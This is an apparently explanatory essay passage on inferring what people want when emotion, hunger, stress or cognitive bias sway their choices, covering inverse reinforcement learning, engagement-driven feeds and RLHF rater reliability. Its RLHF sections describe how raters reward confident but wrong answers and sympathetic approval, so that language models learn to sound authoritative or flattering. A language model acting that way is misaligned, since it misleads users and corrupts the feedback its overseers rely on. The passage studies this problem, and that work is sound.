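In that state, R_e is the person's reward function, k_e is their impatience and b_e is their beliefs. A feeling could also make their choices more erratic, which would change β.

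Suppose Ruth is standing outside the shop. A doughnut is worth 6 to her, and the salad at home, one step away, is worth 11. On a calm evening, k is 0.5 and she is 90% sure there is salad in the fridge, so the salad is worth 0.9 × 11 / 1.5 = 6.6 to her now, and she walks on. The table shows what happens on three other evenings if we ignore noise.

| Ruth's state | What changes | Value of the doughnut | Value of the salad | What would help |
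|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Nothing | 6 | 6.6 | Nothing |
| Craving sugar | The doughnut's reward rises to 8 | 8 | 6.6 | A snack on the train |
| Stressed | k rises to 1 | 6 | 5.0 | A way home that avoids the shop |
| Worried | She thinks there is only a 50% chance of salad | 6 | 3.7 | A message that there is salad in the fridge |

She buys a doughnut on all three evenings. When she craves sugar, the doughnut is temporarily worth more to her, so buying it is fair evidence of a passing want. When she is stressed, she wants the same things as on a calm evening but gives too little weight to the next five minutes. When she is worried, learning one fact would make her go home, since she is neither greedy nor impatient.

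The assistant could tell these evenings apart by changing one thing at a time. A message about the salad would stop the purchase only if worry caused it, and a snack on the train would stop it only if craving did. Stress should also make Ruth impatient about things other than food, such as waiting for a cheaper taxi.

If the assistant knows nothing about Ruth's emotional state, it will average over her possible states. Suppose she buys doughnuts on 10% of calm evenings and 90% of other evenings, and half her evenings are calm. She then buys doughnuts on 50% of evenings overall, so an assistant using the Boltzmann model will infer that she likes doughnuts and salad equally, which isn't true on any evening.

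### Hunger and next week's snack

The economist George Loewenstein's influential paper *Out of Control* (1996) groups hunger, thirst, pain, sexual desire, drug cravings and strong emotions together as visceral factors. They make particular things more desirable, and when they are intense they crowd out almost every other goal. People in a calm, "cold" state underestimate how strong these factors will be and mispredict what they will do in a "hot" one. They also mispredict, while in a hot state, what they will want once it has passed. Loewenstein later called these errors the hot-cold empathy gap.

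In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested this by asking 200 people to choose a healthy or unhealthy snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were hungry. The snack would arrive at one of those two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

| | Snack arrives when they are hungry | Snack arrives just after lunch |
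|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Just after lunch when choosing | 56% | 26% |

People choosing a snack to eat a week later picked an unhealthy one 30 to 36 percentage points more often if they expected to be hungry when they ate it. This is reasonable if hunger changes what they will want. But being hungry while choosing added another 16 to 22 points, although it had no bearing on what they would want a week later. These people seem to have wrongly believed that their current preferences would last.

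A week later, the experimenters unexpectedly let everyone choose again, and far more people took an unhealthy snack than had picked one in advance. Impatience or an unforeseen craving could explain this. Because hunger in this experiment depended on the time of day, late-afternoon tiredness may also explain some of the difference between the groups.

Ruth's assistant therefore needs to know what time of day she wrote her shopping list. A list written at six in the evening will probably contain more doughnuts than she will want by the weekend, while one written after lunch may leave out something she will badly want at six.

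### Losses that cut planning short

Hunger mostly changes what people want. The best evidence that an unpleasant prospect can change how far ahead they look comes from *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012). In that study, 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a known amount, and the aim was to earn as much as possible in two to eight moves. The largest gain was 140, and the largest loss was 140, 100 or 70, depending on the group. The move after the largest loss sometimes brought a large gain.

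With eight moves, there are 256 possible sequences, too many to consider one by one. Huys and colleagues suspected that people stop thinking about a sequence as soon as they reach a large loss in it, which they call pruning. Their model values a move as

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + (1 − x) max Q(s′, a′)

where x is the chance that the person stops planning at that point. The model estimates one value of x for moves with a large loss and another for all other moves. The chance of stopping was higher after a large loss for 40 of the 46 volunteers. The best version of the model, which also allowed for a learnt attraction to boxes that had paid well before, correctly predicted 91% of choices. A model of people who consider every sequence to the end predicted 77%.

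When the large loss was 140, pruning didn't hurt people's results, because an equally good sequence always avoided the loss. Pruning made their results much worse when the loss was 70, yet they pruned about as much. The researchers therefore describe pruning as a reflex rather than a strategy.

An observer who doesn't allow for pruning will misread what these people want. Suppose a sequence loses 100 and then gains 140. Someone who stops thinking at the loss values the sequence at −100 and avoids it. An observer who assumes that this person considered the whole sequence can explain that value only by concluding that the loss feels like −240. The person then seems to hate losing, although they avoided the sequence because they hadn't considered the gain.

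Faulkner, Huys and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals*, found this effect in their data. When their model allowed for pruning, the estimated weight people gave to the large loss fell and the estimated weight they gave to the large gain rose.

Their study mainly tested whether pruning is linked to depression. In the original experiment, volunteers with more symptoms of low mood, all within the healthy range, had pruned more after large losses. Faulkner and colleagues gave the task to 30 people with depression and 31 without. Both groups pruned, replicating the original effect, but the amount did not differ between them and was unrelated to the severity of depression or anxiety. They add that they had already failed to reproduce the original correlation with mood in another study. The new study used only the loss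 of 140, so it did not retest the more striking finding that people keep pruning when it costs them money.

The large loss is a proxy for fear, which neither study measured. The proxy rests on the theory that bad prospects inhibit thought the way threats inhibit movement.

Experimenters have manipulated emotion more directly to study its effect on beliefs. After the attacks of September 2001, Lerner, Gonzalez and colleagues prompted some of 973 Americans to feel angry about terrorism and others to feel afraid of it (*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, 2003). The angry group gave lower estimates of future risks than the fearful group. An observer who assumed that both groups held the same beliefs would have to attribute any difference in their precautions to how much they valued safety.

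### One click record for two selves

Online platforms infer what people want from clicks, viewing time and replies, and they have the same difficulty as Ruth's assistant on a much larger scale. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest obviously loves crisps, so the host could refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

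Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another. After each item, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next with probability p. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Staying for another item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits the platform at all, the averages are

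items per session = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

value of the session = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the part when it wants to leave but the impulsive self keeps scrolling. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and leaves it closed if the session would have a negative value.

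Suppose v is 2 and W is 1.

| Content | p | q | Items per session | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More satisfying | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still | 5/6 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Harder than that | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that sees sessions grow from five items to ten can't tell from their length whether it has doubled the value of a visit or destroyed it. If it keeps making the content harder to stop, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only p (how hard the content is to stop) can change, the content that maximises session length always gives the user zero value.

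Impulsive appeal isn't always harmful. Suppose items that are harder to stop watching are also better, so that v is 2 + 0.8p. At p = 0.5, a session lasts 6 items and is worth 6, an improvement on the original content. Beyond that point, longer sessions are worth less, and the longest, at about 13.6 items, are again worth zero.

The platform in this model is designed only to make its users happy, without regard for advertising or profit. It fails because it treats every click as a considered choice. Anger, boredom or habit could drive the impulsive self without changing the mathematics. The model does make the normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. Which of a person's conflicting wants an assistant should serve is a separate question.

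### Angry tweets

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) used Twitter's ranking algorithm to compare what people engage with and what they say they want. In 2023, the algorithm chose tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger for two minutes or engage in one of several other ways. For the study, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each came from.

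Comparing the two lists accounts for people choosing whom to follow. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the algorithm's tweets differed from the most recent ones.

| What users rated | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the user's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Anger the user felt | +0.27 |
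| Happiness the user felt | +0.12 |
| Whether the user wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the user wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to a chronological feed. The algorithm erred mainly on political tweets, where its choices were much angrier and users wanted them less than the chronological ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's ranking than with a chronological feed.

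Milli and colleagues then built a third list from the tweets each user said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, mostly because it dropped tweets by the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. When people reflect on what they want, they may therefore choose calmer content without being any more open to opposing views.

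The audit shows that engagement and stated wants diverge most on the angriest content. It can't show that anger caused the clicks, because nobody recorded how users felt during ordinary scrolling. The ratings are also biased. People gave them in a paid survey, and if Loewenstein is right, someone calmly rating tweets may not know what they will want in the middle of an argument. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and each comparison covered a single moment.

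Young adults in a smaller study gave similar accounts of their news feeds. According to *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants thought a feed designed to maximise engagement promoted provocative posts even when these went against their real preferences. Some felt it reduced them to a narrow profile based on a handful of clicks.

A later audit suggests that the pattern persisted after Twitter became X. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US election of November 2024. On each account, the language model GPT-4o played one of 14 invented characters, choosing which posts to like and which authors to follow. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the feed of followed accounts and were 39% more common in the algorithmic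 feed. Posts that set groups against each other made up 14% of the first feed and were 32% more common in the second. The algorithmic feed showed left-leaning characters 80% more toxic posts but made no significant difference for right-leaning ones.

These accounts had no preferences of their own, so the audit can't show whether the algorithm served anyone badly. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes a common criticism of automated audits, that an algorithm may simply reflect what it has learnt from users. In this audit, it learnt from GPT-4o's simulation of how an angry conservative or a worried liberal behaves. The accounts were also new, and the algorithmic feed included posts by authors they did not follow, so its extra toxicity came from a wider pool of posts as well as from the ranking.

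In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on their wellbeing or on how they felt about the other party. This is only weak support for the model of two selves, in which longer sessions need not make anyone happier. Wellbeing didn't measurably fall either, and a questionnaire about life satisfaction may be too broad to register a change of feed. The researchers labelled posts by their politics rather than their emotional tone, so the experiment doesn't show whether anger drove the extra engagement.

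It does reveal another problem with the click record. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and their political opinions became more conservative. A platform that later infers their interests from whom they follow will partly be measuring its own influence.

### What a feeling reveals

Emotion causes trouble when an observer ignores it, but it is also evidence. If Ruth bites into her doughnut and looks disappointed, the assistant learns something that the receipt doesn't show. With the feeling included, Bayes' rule becomes

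P(θ | a, e) ∝ P(e | a, θ) P(a | θ) P(θ)

Here e is the feeling Ruth shows after the purchase. Suppose the assistant allows for temptation, so that three doughnuts have raised the probability that she likes doughnuts to only 0.59. It assigns a 10% probability to her looking disappointed if she likes doughnuts, and 50% if she prefers salad and has given in to temptation. One disappointed look then lowers the probability that she likes doughnuts from 0.59 to 0.22. With purchases alone, the assistant would need dozens of evenings to reach 0.22.

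To interpret actions driven by emotion, an observer needs a theory of how feelings follow from events and wants. In *Affective Cognition*, Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015) worked out the theory that ordinary people use. Participants saw a character spin a wheel with three possible prizes and judged how the character felt about the result. Their answers depended on the amount won, how it compared with the average prize, and how large the surprise was. A medium prize makes someone happy if the other prizes were small and disappointed if they were large. Participants could also infer the likely prize from a character's expression, and when they had several clues to the emotion, they combined them much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

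Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023) connected this directly to inverse planning in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. They used a television game show in which two players each secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. The model works in three steps:

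1. It infers from a player's choice how much they care about money, fairness and reputation, and what they expected the other player to do.
2. It compares the outcome with those wants and expectations.
3. It uses the comparisons to predict 20 emotions, including joy, relief, guilt and envy.

Its predictions closely matched those of human observers, but only when it included motives other than money. A player who steals the whole pot has won as much money as possible, yet observers expect the player to feel some guilt. Someone who sees that guilt can infer that the player also cares about fairness or reputation. Similarly, Ruth's guilt about a doughnut would suggest that she was trying not to buy one, whereas disappointment might only mean that it was stale.

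In both studies, the models predicted what observers think other people feel. People share mistaken ideas about emotion, so a model could match observers' judgments perfectly and still be wrong about what the players felt. Inferring what someone wants from what they feel also requires a normative assumption, such as Armstrong's that expressions of regret reveal true reward.

A recent model of driving calculates feelings moment by moment. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, start from a simulated driver who continually predicts what other cars will do and picks the plan with the best expected outcome, counting both progress towards its goals and useful information. They describe emotion on two scales. Valence is how good or bad the driver feels, and arousal is how alert they are:

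valence = how well things now look − how well the driver recently expected them to look

arousal ∝ −[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the driver's estimate of the chance of a collision. Arousal is highest when p is 0.5, but it rises quickly as p increases from zero, so an estimate of 1% already produces 8% of the maximum.

In one scenario, an oncoming car swerves into the driver's lane. As the driver stops trusting the other car to obey the rules, valence falls and arousal rises, a combination that psychologists label anger. Once the driver has avoided the crash, the model returns to a relaxed state. In another scenario, a car ignores a give-way sign. When the driver brakes too late, arousal falls just before the impact, because the crash is now certain in the model. A real driver would presumably be terrified. Schumann and colleagues explain that the model includes uncertainty about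 whether a crash will happen but not about how bad it will be.

The model has so far run only in simulation, and the emotions it generates have not been compared with those of human drivers. It also leaves out the effect of emotion on driving, so the simulated driver's anger never changes how it drives. Using the model to infer a driver's expectations from their anger would require both making that comparison and adding the effect of emotion on driving.

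Very little work on inverse reinforcement learning measures emotion. The models of temptation, false belief and inattention infer everything from actions. SC-AIRL's fragile link with anxiety came from questionnaires, not from how people felt during the game. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017), a survey of 52 papers, deliberately focused on artificial emotions inside the machine, but it also noted how little research had used human emotion to teach machines. *Play with Emotion* (Barthet, Khalifa and colleagues, 2022) still described training on people's self-reported emotions as relatively unexplored. Nobody has yet shown with real people that measuring emotion makes an inferred reward function more accurate.

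### When feelings guide people well

An assistant might therefore give less weight to anything Ruth does when she is upset. The neurologist Antonio Damasio's work suggests that it could then discount some of her best decisions. Damasio studied patients whose brain damage had dulled their emotions, and found that they managed their work and social lives badly. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he proposed that bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, mark options as good or bad from past experience. A person without them has to reason through every choice from the beginning and often chooses poorly.

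The main evidence comes from the Iowa gambling task, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced in *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex*. Players draw cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of occasional large penalties, and the other two pay $50 a card and make a net profit. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks, but patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in emotion and valuation, kept returning to the bad ones. In later experiments, healthy players began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and the patients did not. Some healthy players seemed to choose well before they could explain why.

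Other researchers have challenged both parts of this interpretation. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, asked players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better. These players may have been acting on conscious knowledge, and the sweating may have been a by-product. Fellows and Farah (2005) noticed that the bad decks look good at first because their penalties come late. When they reordered the cards so that the losses came early, patients with the same type of brain damage did as well as healthy people. The patients may originally have struggled to abandon a first impression, rather than lacked a warning feeling.

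The evidence from machines is even weaker. Barthet and colleagues trained programs to play a racing game using records of how excited expert players had felt at each moment. The programs found better ways to drive when they explored more often from situations where their predicted excitement matched the experts'. The researchers present this as confirming Damasio's hypothesis in games. But the experts' excitement also indicates where good drivers are on the track, so the programs could have benefited from it without anything like a gut feeling.

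The gambling task therefore doesn't prove that good decisions depend on bodily feelings, but the more modest claim that feelings often carry useful information doesn't require that proof. If Ruth avoids a street because it makes her uneasy, her unease may come from a near miss with a van there, even if she couldn't explain it. An assistant that treats her unease as noise would send her back down that street.

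Detecting the emotion behind an act is therefore not enough to show that the act was a mistake. In the pruning experiment, the same reflex was a harmless shortcut for one group and a damaging error for another, depending on the size of the loss.

The experimenters had set the payments for the boxes, so they knew what counted as a cost. Ruth's assistant, however, has to compare what she did with what she would have done calmly, and then judge which was better for her. It may assume, as Kleinberg and colleagues do, that the better choice is the one she would prefer on reflection. Even then, not every emotional purchase is a failure. She may later regret a doughnut bought after a bad day, or it may be a small comfort she would have approved of when calm.

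## Inferring intent from ratings and comparisons

If Ruth's assistant can't tell from her purchases whether buying a comforting doughnut was a mistake, it could show her two plans for the evening and ask which she prefers. Developers of language models ask questions like this on a huge scale. They pay people to compare pairs of answers, then infer a reward function from the choices and train the model to write answers that get a high reward. They call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

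Comparisons avoid some of the problems with watching behaviour. The developer picks the options, so they know what the rater could have chosen. But the developer still needs a model of how raters choose.

### The Boltzmann model with two options

RLHF usually has three steps:

1. Developers train a language model on examples of good answers.
2. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices.
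3. Developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with.

The second step relies on this formula:

P(A over B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the Boltzmann model again, with only two options. It gives A a probability of exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))), and dividing the top and bottom by exp(βr(A)) produces the formula above. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Most developers set β to 1 for every rater and every comparison.

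Suppose answer A is confident and wrong, and answer B is cautious and right. After checking the facts, raters would value B 0.5 more than A. But they are in a hurry, and A's confident tone adds 1.5 to the value they give it. They therefore choose A with probability logistic(1), or 73%, and the reward model learns that A is better by 1. Hiring more raters wouldn't help, because the tone sways them all in the same direction.

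### Do people judge by total reward or by regret?

When the task is controlling a robot or playing a game, raters usually compare short clips of behaviour. Most methods assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubted this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They give an example with two clips. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car avoids a crash but scrapes the wall. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car has lost nothing yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

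They proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how much a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. When each action has only one possible outcome,

regret = V*(start) − (reward during the clip + V*(end))

where V* is the most reward that could still follow from a situation. Suppose a walker loses 1 for every step until she gets home.

| Clip | Reward during the clip | V* at the start | V* at the end | Regret |
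|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes from 5 steps away to 3 | −2 | −5 | −3 | 0 |
| Goes from 3 steps away to 5 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 4 |

The totals are equal, so the usual model predicts that raters will choose each clip half the time. If the formula uses regret instead, with β = 1, it predicts that 98% will prefer the walker who is heading home.

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a game in which a van crosses a grid to make a delivery. The van earned 50 for arriving, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learnt these rewards as sums of money, played the game, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average log loss was 0.62 for total reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

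Regret therefore describes these people better, though neither model predicts individual choices well. With small sets of preferences, the regret model led to a nearly optimal delivery policy more often than the total-reward model did. With large sets, both models did so every time, but the total-reward model needed extra comparisons that the researchers collected specifically to help it. Without them, its policy did worse than moving at random.

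The wrong choice of model also changes what the scores mean. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when people judge by regret but a program treats their choices as judgements of reward. The program then learns how good each action was compared with the best one available then. If Ruth approves of turning left at the station because the shop is on the left, "turn left" gets a high score. That score would mislead the assistant after the roadworks.

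For language models, developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that the main training method can be derived by assuming either that raters judge an answer by its result or that they judge whether it was the best decision. The training is the same under both assumptions, but a high score means something different under each. A lucky guess, for example, can have a good result without being the best decision.

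### Confident answers hide errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate answers for overall quality and another group check the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, so a single overall rating can easily hide them.

They then told the language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing raters this instruction. New groups of crowdworkers rated the answers and checked them for errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The table shows how many answers each group marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals.

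| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this. In the first experiment, the researchers slipped in answers to the wrong question, and raters scored these lower than the other answer more than 97% of the time. But raters also marked more factual errors in the misplaced answers, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad first impression apparently affected their judgement of everything else.

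The researchers knew what they were testing, so their checks aren't a perfectly neutral standard. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is also weak. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality, but the two models differed in many other ways.

### When there may be no preference to find

Raters also disagree with themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two public datasets for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for the same help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor. Among pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings,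 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

The more consistent raters judged prompts to be 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent ones, so these differences don't average out as random ones would. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues don't know whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. Consistency doesn't prove good judgement, because a rater can consistently misread the question.

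They argue that some ratings have no preference behind them. Few people have a view on how good "Hi there!" is, but raters have to give it a number. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice. One rater twice scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the next.

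Asking raters for their reasons may not help. In an experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two answers and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected answer. This suggests that many of the original preferences were weak, and that an explanation is poor evidence of why someone chose an answer. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, because the swap came after them.

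Wu also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model by reversing some of them. Reversing 16% of labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and reversing 33% halved it in a larger one. The damage barely showed in the usual test of a reward model, which counts how often it ranks a pair correctly. With 10% of labels reversed, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Reversing labels on close calls did far more harm than reversing the same number on clear ones. This is worrying because a rater's mood or the wording of an answer probably matters most on close calls.

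### Haste, fatigue and mood

Ruth buys different food when she is stressed, so a stressed rater might well prefer different answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) says there is limited direct evidence on how fatigue, mood or time pressure affects preference labels, and notes that datasets rarely record raters' working conditions. Most of what researchers know about strain in this industry comes from studies of content moderators, who look at violent or abusive material all day.

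Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that distressed raters may favour answers that offer immediate sympathy and approval, and they propose a way to test this. If a fraction f of labels comes from distressed raters, and distress raises the probability of choosing a sympathetic answer by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a choice that would have been 50–50 becomes 53–47 in favour of the sympathetic answer, and the reward model scores that answer 0.12 higher.

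The last step of RLHF can turn this small difference into a large one. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the sympathetic answer over the other by exp(0.12 / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds increase by a factor of 3.3.

A large workforce gives less protection than you would expect from its size. Suppose 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 that share a schedule and an employer, and the correlation between judgements within a group is 0.1. Their labels then contain about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the hypothesis is right, raters' preferences should drift during a long session or after a run of distressing prompts. Companies could check this using their records of who rated what and when.

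Employers also influence raters directly. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, compare RLHF to a survey whose designers tell respondents in advance how to interpret "good", then filter out or merge their disagreements. They argue that RLHF falls short of normal survey standards, such as defining whose opinions the results represent. Their evidence comes from documents OpenAI has published since 2017, so it concerns how companies collect feedback more than how raters think. If Ruth followed such instructions, her choices would partly reflect what the company wanted.

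### A separate β for each type of feedback

One response to unreliable feedback is to measure how reliable each kind is. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) considers three kinds: demonstrating a task, comparing two ways of doing it, and pressing a stop button while a robot does it. The Boltzmann model covers all three, because a demonstration is a series of choices between actions and pressing the button is a choice of when to stop. But people may find it easy to compare two routes and hard to steer a robot along one, so a single β is unlikely to suit both.

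To estimate β for each type of feedback, the researchers told people what to aim for, collected their feedback, and chose the β that made that feedback most probable. They then used those values to infer unknown rewards.

In simulations, setting β too high did much more damage than setting it too low. Suppose Ruth slips and picks an option worth 2 less to her than the alternative. With β = 1, her true reward function gives that choice a probability of 12%, so the assistant can still consider that function plausible. With β = 5, the probability is about 1 in 22,000, so one slip makes the assistant all but rule it out. If Ruth chooses perfectly and β is set too low, her true reward function still fits her choices at least as well as any other, but the assistant takes longer to become confident.

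A fitted β also helped when simulated people had certain systematic biases, such as giving too little weight to later rewards, but it made no difference when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, it often did much worse than a correct model of the bias.

β also determines which kind of feedback is most informative. Demonstrations revealed more than comparisons when people were consistent, but less when they were erratic. A demonstration allows many possible actions, so an erratic person will often do something uninformative, whereas a well-chosen comparison offers only two useful options. An assistant can use this when deciding what to ask next.

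Ghosal and colleagues also tried the method on seven people, with slippery controls that made demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved what the program learnt from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Seven people are too few to show how large the benefit is. The method also requires people to pursue an assigned goal, which they may do more carefully than they would pursue their own.

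### Giving less weight to choices that look biased

A β for all comparisons still treats a simple question and a misleading one alike. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues give every choice its own β:

1. A language model reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that the choice reflects a cognitive bias.
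2. A formula turns this into a weight: β = logistic(k(θ − D)). The threshold θ is the value of D at which β is 0.5, and k sets how sharply β falls around it.
3. The reward model trains on all the choices, using each one's own β.
4. The main language model trains on the resulting scores as usual.

With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, β is 0.95 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.05 for one with D = 0.8.

A classic puzzle shows the effect. Linda is a former philosophy student who cares deeply about discrimination. Asked which is more likely, most people say she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement rather than a bank teller. That can't be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters choose the feminist bank teller and one chooses the bank teller. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting score for the wrong answer is 1.1 higher than for the right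 one. If the detector gives D = 0.8 to the three wrong choices and 0.2 to the right one, the right answer scores about 2.6 higher instead.

This works only if the weights differ between choices. Lowering β to 0.1 for all four raters would only increase the wrong answer's lead from 1.1 to 11, because behaviour determines only the product of β and the reward. D must also depend on what the rater chose. If it depended only on whether the question was misleading, the detector would also discount the one rater who was not misled.

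Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases. The BRU dataset has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy. The CogBias dataset has about 29,000 usable cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a correct answer and a biased one, then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, gave the correct answer to new questions.

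| Training | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 41% |
| Simulated ratings, β = 1 throughout | 2% | 10% |
| Simulated ratings, β from the detector | 68% | 49% |

Ordinary training taught the model to give the biased answer almost every time. Other fixed values of β and random values did no better. The detector's weights prevented this failure on both datasets. But guessing between two answers would give 50%, so only the CogBias result shows that the model learnt to avoid biases. The BRU test had just 21 questions, and the improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

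When simulated raters preferred the biased answer five times out of six, the method still raised the share of correct answers on CogBias to 54%, compared with 2% without it. To check for side effects, the researchers ran the CogBias-trained model on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. Its score fell by 0.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This is reassuring, but one test covers only a small part of what a language model does.

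Success depended heavily on how reliably the detector recognised each bias. For the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it recognised less than 55% of the time, they rose by at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the detector for CogBias where it was systematically wrong, and used labelled examples to choose k and θ.

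No real raters took part. Every question had a known correct answer, so a detector could recognise a biased choice simply by solving the puzzle. The results therefore show that the weighting works when a language model is more accurate than the raters, but not that a detector can find bias in a choice between two pieces of advice, where there may be no correct answer.

### Whose idea of rationality?

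Suppose Ruth has had a bad day and asks for two plans for the evening: a run and a salad, or a film and a doughnut. She prefers the second. A detector could classify her choice as putting too much weight on immediate reward, set D to 0.8 and reduce β to 0.05. The choice would then barely affect the reward model, though it may have been exactly what she wanted.

Horter and colleagues recognise this danger and call it paternalism. They assume that people have true preferences which bias can hide, and that the aim is to learn what someone would choose without the bias. They also say they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works well in Linda's case, because probability theory settles the answer. It is weaker in Ruth's case. Experiments can show that people give extra weight to the present, but someone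 still has to decide how much is too much, and that decision is one of Armstrong's normative assumptions.

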